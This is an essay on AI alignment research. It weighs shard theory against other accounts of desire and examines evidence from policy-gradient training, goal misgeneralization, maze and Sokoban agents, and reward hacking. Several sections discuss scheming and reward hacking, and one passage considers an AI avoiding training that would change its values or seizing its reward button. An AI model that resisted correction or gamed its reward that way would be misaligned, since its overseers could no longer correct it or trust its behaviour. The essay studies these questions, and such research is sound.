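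Byrnes partly disagreed. He said that a person who isn't hungry still wants to impress their friends, and he put this desire in the same category as wanting to eat. He also doubted that words are so important, because people often struggle to put their values into words. Millidge replied that he meant abstract concepts in general. He agreed that status is rewarding, but said that what earns status depends on the values of the people around you.

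After these concessions, reward supplies much of the motivation and culture supplies much of the content. This seems plausible and fits the effect of family upbringing on social values, though parents' rewards could also explain that effect. Millidge calls his proposal speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. If the main idea is right, learning from human text may be the feature of human learning that matters most for comparison with language models, and reward may matter less.

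### Is planning a tool of the drives?

Pope and Turner can reply to much of this because, in their account, the baby's drives also influence which plan she follows, so they never claimed that people run on reflexes. A rat that has eaten its fill still has a world model in which the lever produces pellets, but it stops pressing because its drive for pellets is no longer active. The devaluation test shows whether an action depends on the current value of one outcome, so an animal with hundreds of unrelated drives could pass it.

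I think this reply is right as far as the rats are concerned.

Reinforced drives can even explain some human plans that look like evidence of a master goal. Byrnes cites an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a person enjoys thinking about studying Swahili but doesn't enjoy studying it, so they keep intending to study and never do. Byrnes suspects that people's wishes about their own desires come largely from the drive for social status, while the desires themselves come from hundreds of sources. A tidy life plan may therefore come from one drive among many.

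The reply works less well for goals taken from instructions. When the Dutch researchers asked people to press only for the snack they still wanted, people did so almost perfectly, although nobody had rewarded them for following that rule in that game. A shard theorist can attribute this to a general drive to follow instructions, reinforced in childhood, but such a drive can take on nearly any aim that can be put into words and can operate in situations the person has never met. That seems to leave little of the claim that drives are active mainly in situations like those in which they were reinforced.

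### Desire as the source of reward

Pope and Turner define a value as an influence on decisions, which is close to what many philosophers say about desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. On this theory, if Nora desires tea, she is disposed to get herself some, and any pleasant feelings about tea are a side effect.

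The philosopher Timothy Schroeder rejects this action theory of desire and favours one that defines desire by reward-based learning. *Desire* (Schroeder, 2006) distinguishes both from theories that define desire by pleasure. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one of his objections to the action theory is that habits and intentions also move people to act, so moving people to act can't be what makes something a desire. The overtrained rat illustrates the problem, because it works for pellets that it apparently doesn't want.

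In Schroeder's theory, to desire something for its own sake is to represent it in a way that feeds the brain's reward signal. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be happy. When he sees that she is, his representation of her happiness contributes to a signal from his dopamine neurons. That signal helps select what he does now, and over time it forms habits and new desires.

The order of events differs from the one in shard theory:

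- Shard theory: reward → reinforcement → values → action
- Schroeder: desires → reward signal → action, habits and further desires

Schroeder can accept the same facts about dopamine as Pope and Turner. But they see the baby's learned tendency to grab a juice pouch as the beginning of a value, while he sees it as only a habit. In Schroeder's view, the baby desires juice for its own sake once the thought of juice can produce the reward signal without depending on juice's link to sugar. He can agree with Turner that people don't usually want reward itself, because he thinks they want whatever their brains represent as a reward.

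This dispute is partly about words, but it affects what the evidence shows. If habits are values, the cinema popcorn study is evidence that human values depend on the situation. If Schroeder is right, the study shows only that habits depend on the situation, and a person's desires could be much steadier than their behaviour.

Schroeder's theory also has problems. The reviewer's example is a hungry child reaching for a roll. Because appetite comes and goes, Schroeder has to say that the child doesn't want to eat the roll for its own sake, but out of an underlying desire to keep things like blood sugar at the right level. The reviewer reasonably doubts this. Dopamine neurons also respond to novelty, and some respond to pain, so their signal doesn't neatly correspond to getting what one wants. Disputes about what dopamine signals are therefore a bigger problem for Schroeder's theory than for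 shard theory.

### Many ends and flexible plans

This evidence best fits a picture of people as flexible planners with many, partly conflicting ends. Situation-bound drives alone can't explain why so many players start planning after they are given an explanation. The smokers whose plans to quit fail are hard to explain with a single objective, and nobody has identified what that objective would be. Schroeder's theory doesn't identify one either, because any number of things can contribute to the reward signal.

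The experiments involve snacks, coins and a few days of practice, so they can't show how far a long-term aim governs someone's life. Diary studies suggest that intentions are poor predictors of behaviour that people have repeated many times. But the study of people with alcohol use disorder linked goal-directed behaviour to how much their intentions affected their drinking. Explicit aims seem to make a real difference, though how much depends on the person and the habit.

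This is close to what Carlsmith calls a "messy" way of being goal-directed, and it is not enough to support step 3. If networks resemble people, we should expect them to have scattered goals but also to be able to adopt an explicit aim and plan for it in unfamiliar situations. A network would need only one such aim, guiding its plans for long enough, to scheme as Carlsmith's politician does.

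## Does reward shape a neural network in the same way?

Step 2 of the argument is that training a neural network resembles human learning in the respects that matter. One way to check this is to look at the rule that turns a reward into a change in the learner. Neuroscientists still disagree about the brain's rule, but the rule for networks is known because engineers wrote it. It is much harder to know what that rule produces after millions of repetitions, and researchers have had to look inside trained networks to find out.

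### The policy-gradient update

Many standard reinforcement learning methods are policy-gradient methods. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and PPO, a popular method from 2017, is a refinement of it. When a network has taken action *a* in situation *s*, REINFORCE changes its parameters by

Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, Δθ is the change to them, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, a, in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is a list with one number for each parameter, which measures how fast log π(a|s) would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Changing the parameters in proportion to these numbers makes the same action more likely the next time the situation arises.

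R is the reward or, in a long game, the total reward that followed the action. The baseline b is usually an estimate of the reward the learner could expect anyway, which makes R − b a kind of reward prediction error. When R − b is negative, the action becomes less likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the steps.

Reward therefore enters the formula only as a multiplier. The list of numbers depends on the network, the situation and the action, and is the same whether the reward is 1 or 100. If a parameter had no influence on the action in that situation, its entry is zero, and even a very large reward doesn't change it. So reward determines how strongly, and in which direction, training changes the computations that produced the action. In the basic method, the network doesn't receive the reward as an input.

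This is close to Pope and Turner's description of what reward does in the brain. Reward can strengthen computations a network already has, but gradient descent can also build new ones, which is how a network that starts from random numbers learns. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general.

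The logarithm has a purpose too. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so each update is smaller for actions that the policy already takes often. This compensates for the fact that those actions get more updates. If we leave out the baseline, which makes no difference on average, and average over all the actions the policy might take, the probabilities cancel:

average update = α Σ π(a|s) R(a) ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = α ∇ Σ π(a|s) R(a)

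The last sum is the expected reward. A single update only makes one action more or less likely, but on average the updates push the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. People who think reward just reinforces behaviour tend to emphasise the effect of a single update, while people who expect training to produce reward-seekers emphasise the average effect.

### One rewarded grab

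Suppose a very small policy decides whether to grab. It has two features, "juice visible" and "in the kitchen", which are 1 when true and 0 when false. Each feature has a weight, and the probability of grabbing is

π(grab) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the features and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Both weights start at 0, so the probability is 0.5 in every situation.

The policy now happens to grab in the kitchen with juice in view, and gets a reward of 1. In a policy like this, the gradient for each weight is (1 − π(grab)) times its feature, which is 0.5 for both. If α is 1 and b is 0, each weight rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The probabilities become:

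| Situation | Sum of active weights | Probability of grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Juice visible, in the kitchen | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Juice visible, somewhere else | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| No juice, in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| No juice, somewhere else | 0 | 0.50 |

This is a simple example of a contextual drive, and nothing in the policy represents reward. The policy is most likely to grab in the situation where it was rewarded, somewhat more likely than before in situations that share a feature with it, and no more likely than before anywhere else.

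The update gave the kitchen as much credit as the juice because both were present. Later experience can separate them. Suppose the baseline has risen to 0.5, and the policy grabs in a kitchen without juice and gets nothing. R − b is now −0.5, so the kitchen weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. The juice weight stays the same because its feature was 0. If training never includes a kitchen without juice, or juice outside the kitchen, the updates can't distinguish which of the two mattered.

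The last row of the table depends on the policy having no bias, a parameter that acts like a feature that is always on. Most networks have biases. If this policy had one, the same reward would also raise it by 0.5, and the probability of grabbing would rise to 0.62 even with no juice and no kitchen. So the same rule can produce a narrow drive or a general tendency, depending on the features available. A large network learns its own features, and some of them may be active in a very wide range of situations.

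The model also has no memory and can't look ahead, so no amount of reward could have turned it into a planner. It shows how reward can create contextual drives, but it can't show that a large network would have only such drives.

### Does a trained network want reward?

Textbooks describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward signal. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that many researchers wrongly concluded from this that the trained system would itself try to maximise reward.

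He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not explicitly represent reward. The second condition is needed because an agent that does its task well will also get a lot of reward, so we can only distinguish it from a reward optimizer when it has to choose between the task and the reward.

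Turner's example is an AI that learns to put trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. As with the baby and her juice, training strengthens drives towards the task rather than the reward signal. Even if the AI later works out what the button does, becoming a button-presser would interfere with putting trash away, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner disputes the objection that, because training selects for high reward, it should produce agents that seek reward. He argues that the same reasoning fails for evolution, which didn't produce people who care mainly about leaving descendants. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

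Some theorems prove that certain algorithms eventually find the best policy for a given reward. They assume conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every action often enough. An AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Turner points out that if the theorems applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would inevitably cross the world to take it.

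I find these arguments convincing against the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. They are weaker as a prediction of what training will produce, because they show only that other outcomes are possible.

Some of the disagreement is also about words. Turner once challenged the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a workshop for saying, as Turner understood him, that trained systems would maximise reward. One reader suggested that Bengio may have meant only that the *training process* searches for a policy with high reward. That claim is true, and Turner doesn't deny it, but he was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about the trained policies.

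In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which don't use an explicit model of the environment to work out what actions will lead to. The original essay had said that the choice of algorithm might matter but that the main lessons probably applied generally. The restriction makes the claim easier to defend, but it complicates the comparison with people. People plan at least some of the time, so a claim about model-free learners doesn't obviously cover the human case that inspired it.

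### Systems that search for reward

Some systems use reward while they are acting as well as in training. For example, a developer can have a language model write 50 answers, score each one with a reward model (a network trained to predict people's ratings), and return the answer with the highest score. The system as a whole searches for a high score, regardless of the language model's own drives. Turner accepts that a system could be built to maximise reward. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to get as much reward as possible, which he says would seize control of its reward. But he doubts that real training leads to anything similar.

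AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is a harder case. Its network estimates how likely each position is to lead to a win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves. The network then trains further on the resulting games. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that this system does optimise reward, because the search corrects the network's mistakes. If the network overvalues capturing pieces, a deep enough search will find the captures that lose the game. Such programs will also give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, because only winning is rewarded.

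Turner replied that the network may have learned to value things that merely correlated with winning in the past. He would agree with Branwen if most of the system's strength came from searching over the reward itself, but he doesn't think it does.

Chess and Go can't show whether AlphaZero pursues reward or winning, because it can't get its reward without winning. To find out, someone would have to change the scoring after training so that a loss counted as a win. The program would then start losing on purpose if it had unlimited search, but would keep trying to win if it relied mostly on its network. Turner has suggested that the key factor is probably how much of the computation comes from search at the time of acting, which seems right.

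Branwen also argues that the claim can fail within Turner's restriction. Suppose that only the left of two buttons gives reward, and REINFORCE trains a simple network to press it. If the reward then moves to the right button, the network keeps pressing left. But a network with a memory, which receives a record of its recent rewards and is trained by the same method through many such switches, learns to change buttons after a few unrewarded presses. It can still change buttons in this way when its parameters are no longer being updated.

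In the second network, reward is an input as well as a multiplier, so training can build a policy that follows reward when it moves. This doesn't make the network a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the task offers no possible goal except reward. But it shows that we can't infer what a trained system is like just from the simplicity of its training rule.

### Agents that understand their own training

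The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more general objection when the essay came out. Reward signals never match the intended task perfectly, so a system that understands the world well and chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than one that tries to do the task. Because gradient descent favours higher-scoring policies, Christiano would expect it to find reward-seeking ones over time.

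Turner answered that an agent influences which experiences it learns from. He imagined an agent that had always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and could now go through a maze to get a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. So it stays out of the maze and never receives the reward that would have changed what it seeks.

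Another reader thought this was an odd combination of abilities, because an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and planning systems that predict a high reward generally pursue it. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens it long before they knew about reward circuits, so an agent could foresee a similar change in its own values and avoid it. Another commenter suggested that the agent's plans would depend on what it had already learned to value, in this case raspberries. The dispute is about whether capable planners would use predicted reward to choose their plans or merely know about it.

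For scheming, it may not matter much who is right. Even if Turner is right that AIs won't want reward, that alone wouldn't protect us against scheming, because a schemer collects reward in training without wanting it for its own sake. An agent that foresees how training would change it and acts to protect its current values is also doing much of what a schemer does. In a remark included in Turner's essay, Pope said that the trash-collecting AI would probably want control of the button after all, so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

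*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a simple mathematical model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate. A drive to pick up trash gains strength only from tasks that involve trash, but a habit of working out what will be rewarded can gain strength from every task. In the model, such reasoning can be very rare at first and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. Turner himself mentioned in 2022 that a broad curriculum might reinforce thoughts about reward in this way.

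In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the alignment research group Geodesic describes a rich-get-richer effect in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. This fits the formula, because an action the policy never takes never gets an update. Both models are deliberately simple, so they can show that an effect is possible but not how common it is in practice.

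They also explain why Turner has changed his mind about one of his arguments. In 2022, he considered why an AI early in training wouldn't think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought reinforced. He replied that one might as well ask why it wouldn't think about the wall being blue. By December 2025, he had dropped this argument, because a language model has already read about reward in pretraining and may well have such thoughts when reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a true reward optimizer.

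Many people thought that reward hacking, such as language models cheating on coding tests, had refuted *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner replied that the term covers two different things. A model that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to pass, whereas a reward optimizer would try to increase the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting the program that calculates it. He is right about the difference, but he admits that nobody can reliably test why a model cheated. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later added that reward-seeking is fully compatible with its main point and that he considers various forms of it very likely.

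### The coin, the wall and the keys

The experiments on small game-playing agents predate most of this debate, but they are still some of the clearest evidence about how reward shapes a network. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the two were paired like the juice and the kitchen in the example above.

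When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a follow-up in which an agent trained in the same way got the coin in about 59% of levels. A program that chose randomly among moves to the right got it in about 56%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever while the coin was in view behind it.

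Langosco and colleagues also looked at the two parts of their agent separately. PPO trains a policy, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and so helps supply the baseline. The critic gave its highest values to scenes at the end of the level, and the presence of the coin made no noticeable difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although it should have stopped at the wall if the policy had shared the critic's standard. The same rewards had taught the policy to value going right and the critic to value being at the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin.

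In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen. This resembles the way people come to value money for itself, when it was useful only for what it could buy.

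These results support Turner's claim that a network can learn to pursue something that went along with reward instead of reward itself. They also show that what the network learns to pursue depends heavily on how varied its training is. In the coin game, a few randomly placed coins greatly reduced the problem, and more reduced it further. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

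This is encouraging for developers, but they have to know what to vary. The researchers could easily see that the coin and the wall always appeared together, but such pairings may be much less obvious in the training of a large AI system. A little variety isn't always enough, either. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, the agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the area where it could appear was quite large.

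The correction also poses a problem for step 3. Training in more varied situations produced an agent that went for the coin nearly everywhere, although step 3 might have led us to expect more situational drives. Varied training can therefore make a network's behaviour more unified, at least when every situation rewards the same thing.

### Two pulls in a maze

The best example of contextual drives in a network comes from one of those maze agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco's team had trained with PPO. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. Turner proposed and supervised the study, so it was partly a test of his own ideas.

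When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two places forked. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time.

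The most interesting of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. It helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps to the cheese. Cheese just across a wall seems to attract the network more than cheese that is the same number of steps away but farther off on the screen. This is hard to explain if the network is only weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it, and it is a lot like how the shopper is more tempted by sweets when she can see them.

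The researchers then examined 128 grids of numbers, called channels, about halfway through the network. The grids roughly correspond to the layout of the maze, and eleven of them tracked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the preferred move changed in only 11%.

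In many mazes, changing one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer sent the network towards a place with no cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking machinery that the researchers didn't find.

The researchers could also influence the two pulls separately. Subtracting the pattern of activity that the cheese normally causes made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a pattern associated with the corner made it more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once had both effects. However, each pattern changed the network's behavior in only one direction. Adding the cheese pattern didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't weaken the pull of the corner.

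Shard theory would predict this result, and the evidence from inside the network makes it more convincing than the human puzzles, which one can always explain by assuming another drive. But the three distances improved the predictions by only 11 percentage points, which leaves many of the choices unexplained. The network also has just two known pulls, both from one ambiguity in its training. That is weak evidence that a network trained on thousands of tasks would have thousands of separate values.

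### A planner that nobody designed

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game through model-free training. Nobody had given the network a model of the game or a search procedure, but it behaved as if it planned. For example, it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

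The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. These probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board. Together, their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over that time, so the network seemed to be improving its plan.

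To test whether these plans affected what the agent did, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then edited the agent's internal activity to represent the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. In levels where the agent had to choose its own route, it took the long one 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size worked about 30% of the time. Editing the planned route of a box was less reliable, succeeding 56% to 81% of the time.

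Other researchers have worked out much of how this kind of network plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity. They also found that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and that training encourages this behavior.

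*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plans to particular channels, each of which represents movement in one direction. The network extends a route forwards from a box and backwards from a target, one square at a time. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the route. If two routes are possible for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the network's success rate by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the remaining channels.

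This suppression looks like the bidding that Pope and Turner describe. But the competing routes all end with a box on a target, whereas a baby's drives for juice and company lead to different results.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal it has learned. That goal differs slightly from the reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, but the channels that hold the plans don't record a plan's length. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target sooner. The researchers could get the network to take a longer route by making that route connect first. So Turner's claim still holds in this case, even though the network plans.

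The evidence supports step 3 less well. Model-free reinforcement learning produced a network that forms plans for an outcome and carries them out in puzzles it has never seen, although the formula makes it look as if this kind of learning could only build up habits. The network's design may have helped, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it repeats its computations several times before each move. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more ordinary network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

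Every Sokoban puzzle also rewards the same thing, so there was little basis for separate drives to form. The maze network learned to move toward both the cheese and the corner because its training never separated them. The coin-game agent's training was just as ambiguous, but its policy mostly learned to go right. Similar training can evidently produce scattered drives, a single crude tendency or a planner, so we can't predict which of these a larger system will have just from the resemblance between policy-gradient updates and reinforcement in the brain.

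## How do brains and gradient descent differ, and does it matter?

In late 2023, Belrose and Pope published an essay called "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argue partly by contrasting AIs with children. Nobody can observe and edit everything in a child's brain, so parents rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most people still turn out reasonably kind. Developers can see and adjust every number in a network, so Belrose and Pope expect developers to do better than parents. They write that for AIs, "we are the innate reward system", meaning that developers play the role that built-in rewards play in the brain.

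In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) replied that people can hold secret desires for years and that human kindness depends on particular inborn drives. Byrnes also said that Pope and Belrose's argument fails for any AI whose training differs much from that of today's language models.

Pope uses a difference between brains and networks to argue that developers can control AI, and a resemblance between them to predict what an AI's values will be like. He can be right about both only if the differences don't affect whether training produces scattered values.

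### A lifetime or a species?

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope prefers to compare AI training with learning over a human lifetime, rather than with evolution as Yudkowsky does. To explain why, he divides every learning system into three levels. The top level is the instructions for how to learn, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI. The middle level is what the system has learned, stored in the connections between neurons or in a network's parameters. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this learning to the current situation. Evolution works on the top level, and gradient descent works on the middle one.

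Yudkowsky uses ice cream as an example. Evolution shaped our ancestors to want things like honey and gazelle meat, but ice cream, which came later, suits human taste buds better than anything in the ancestral world. An AI might likewise do what its developers want in training and later pursue something they never foresaw. Pope replies that people who like ice cream today have eaten it, and their reward circuits responded. They didn't first learn to like gazelle and then switch. He sees our ancestors and modern people as two training runs with the same code and different data, so he isn't surprised that their tastes differ. He concludes that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because they often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

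Pope thinks human abilities advanced suddenly because culture let each generation pass on some of what it had learned. He concludes that if we understand this mechanism, and AI development lacks it, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting the pace of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap, since the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection to his standard is fair, but a past case is much weaker evidence once we know that the new case works differently.

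In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defended the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they agree that gradient descent is very unlike natural selection, but they think the difference makes matters worse. The instructions for a whole human brain had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. The simplest way for evolution to make people look like good friends was to make them actually be good friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so it needs that shortcut much less.

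This is a plausible guess about friendship, but a small genome can't be enough to produce it. Lions have small genomes too, and as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out, they routinely kill other lions' cubs.

Their supplement also contains something close to step 3 of the argument. They discuss Llama 3.1 405B, a 126-layer language model from 2024 that can take only about 500 steps in sequence before it produces its next piece of text. Their "wild guess" is that this model is an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns, with a lot of overlap and coherence between them. This description is striking coming from two of the best-known pessimists about AI, but it was about the models of 2024, and by August 2025 they already found newer ones less shallow.

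Other versions of the argument hardly rely on evolution. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarises the central claim of the book it discusses: you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that natural selection or training produced it. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, a character called Simplicia objects to this kind of pessimism by pointing out that engineers train systems for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for.

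The 2026 essay *the evolution argument sucks* argues that no genome could reliably give every adult the same abstract goal, whatever their upbringing, so evolution's failure to do this tells us almost nothing about training a network directly. One reader replied that the underlying argument doesn't depend on evolution. If training adjusts a very complicated system until it scores well, we can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so we can't be confident about what it will do elsewhere. Another reader thought that a human lifetime was a better comparison than evolution, but that experiments on language models were better evidence than either.

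Pope is right that a lifetime is closer to AI training in how learning works. The first reader is also right, as the agent that ran past the coin shows. But this dispute matters less to the question of scattered values than one might expect, because Yudkowsky and Pope both compare AI training to a process that gave people many values. Both comparisons therefore suggest that an AI could have many too. They differ mainly over how closely those values would match what the developers rewarded.

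### How each connection gets its share of the credit

Gradient descent on a neural network uses a procedure called backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the result. Suppose that an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 0.5 and then through a second one of strength −1. The output is 1 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. If the output should have been higher, the first connection needs to become weaker, because the second reverses its effect. Backpropagation takes this into account:

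change to first connection = learning rate × error × (−1) × 1

Here the error is the desired output minus the actual output, the −1 is the strength of the second connection, and the final 1 is the input.

The brain has no obvious way to adjust one connection based on the strength of another further along. How a connection changes probably depends mostly on the activity of the two neurons it joins and on chemical signals, such as dopamine, that reach many connections at once. A brain could still learn by varying its connections at random and keeping the changes that coincide with better results, but this would be slow and noisy. Neuroscientists haven't settled whether the brain can approximate backpropagation. Pope mentions attempts to train artificial networks with more biologically realistic rules as one of many ideas that mostly haven't worked very well.

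Belrose and Pope think the precision of gradient descent protects us from scheming. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, they argue, training could dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and use it for something that improves performance. Byrnes points out that a person can have a secret desire for years, never act on it, and think millions of other thoughts without losing it. He guesses that the brain changes desires mainly through prediction errors in reward, a much cruder tool than gradient descent. Belrose replies that she doesn't see why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and asks how we know that it doesn't.

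Byrnes concedes that gradient descent may do better than the brain here. But whether it removes a desire depends largely on whether the desire has any effect during training. A policy-gradient update doesn't change parameters that had no influence on the action. If an AI spends effort on a plot during training, the updates may well remove the plot, because that effort lowers the AI's reward. A desire that stays dormant throughout training is much more likely to survive, although updates made for other reasons may damage it. Contextual drives are dormant most of the time, so precise credit assignment is least effective against the kind of value that shard theory predicts.

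Precise control over a model also doesn't mean that developers understand it. Byrnes agrees that they can inspect and adjust every parameter of a language model, but he thinks it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why a model answered "apple" and not "banana". Engineers could explain much sooner why an airplane they built has an odd tendency to pitch left.

Backpropagation may make values somewhat less tied to particular situations. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions that training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour broadly, whereas people's personalities rarely change that much because of a few recent rewards. The essay tentatively suggests that backpropagation causes this difference. If so, what is learned in one situation would affect behaviour in other situations more in a network than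 in a brain.

### Where reward comes from

People have many inborn reward signals, several of which depend on the state of the body. There may be a practical reason for this. In a 2023 study, Zack Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep several bodily needs satisfied. Some agents had a single learner that tried to improve one overall measure of success. Others had a separate learner for each need and acted on the learners' combined preferences. The agents with separate learners explored more without any special encouragement, adapted better when their surroundings changed, and coped better as the number of needs grew.

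These results help explain why evolution might have favoured separate drives in animals. They don't show that a network will develop separate drives by itself, because the researchers built the separation in.

Developers usually train language models in a way that is closer to the single learner. A reward model may rate an answer, or a program may check whether code works, and training uses the resulting score. A language model also has nothing like the bodily states, such as hunger and tiredness, that turn many human drives on and off. This makes scattered values less likely in an AI, although a model trained on many kinds of tasks could still develop separate drives for them.

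Developers can also choose what to reward, which parents can't. The essay on selective breeding notes that people often find it rewarding to humiliate, cheat or hurt someone, and that those who raise them have to work against this. Dog breeders had more freedom. They selected animals for good behaviour in settings people controlled, and dogs now have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves. The essay concludes that AI training combines the fine adjustments of human learning with a breeder's freedom to choose, but that a superintelligent dog might not give humanity a future it would want.

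Byrnes said he couldn't make sense of the claim that developers are an AI's innate reward system, at least for a brain-like AI, and wasn't quite sure what it meant even for language models. Belrose explained that it just means developers directly update the AI's circuitry. That explanation doesn't address where human kindness comes from, which Byrnes considers most important.

Byrnes thinks Belrose and Pope have mixed up two explanations of how children become kind. In one, children have inborn drives to be kind, fit in and imitate people they admire. In the other, adults make children kind by rewarding and punishing them. Byrnes mostly believes the first. He finds crediting parents for a kind adult almost as absurd as crediting them for the adult's four-chambered heart. Twin studies support him on personality, though less clearly on social values.

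If he is right, developers can't expect to make an AI kind just by copying how parents reward children. He estimates that describing the inborn drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of simplified code, which nobody knows how to write. Belrose and Pope find the simplicity of these drives encouraging, but it doesn't help developers much until someone works out that code.

Byrnes says human ratings don't fill the gap either, because they reflect what adults like, not the drives they were born with. Ratings would capture an adult's sense of humour, for example, but not the inborn circuit behind laughter. He adds that ratings may capture adult preferences well enough, but this would need its own argument.

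An inborn drive can affect choices far outside the situations that shaped it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers to give Byrnes's spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away to ever affect him, and nobody would find out. He would still refuse, because just thinking about their suffering is unpleasant.

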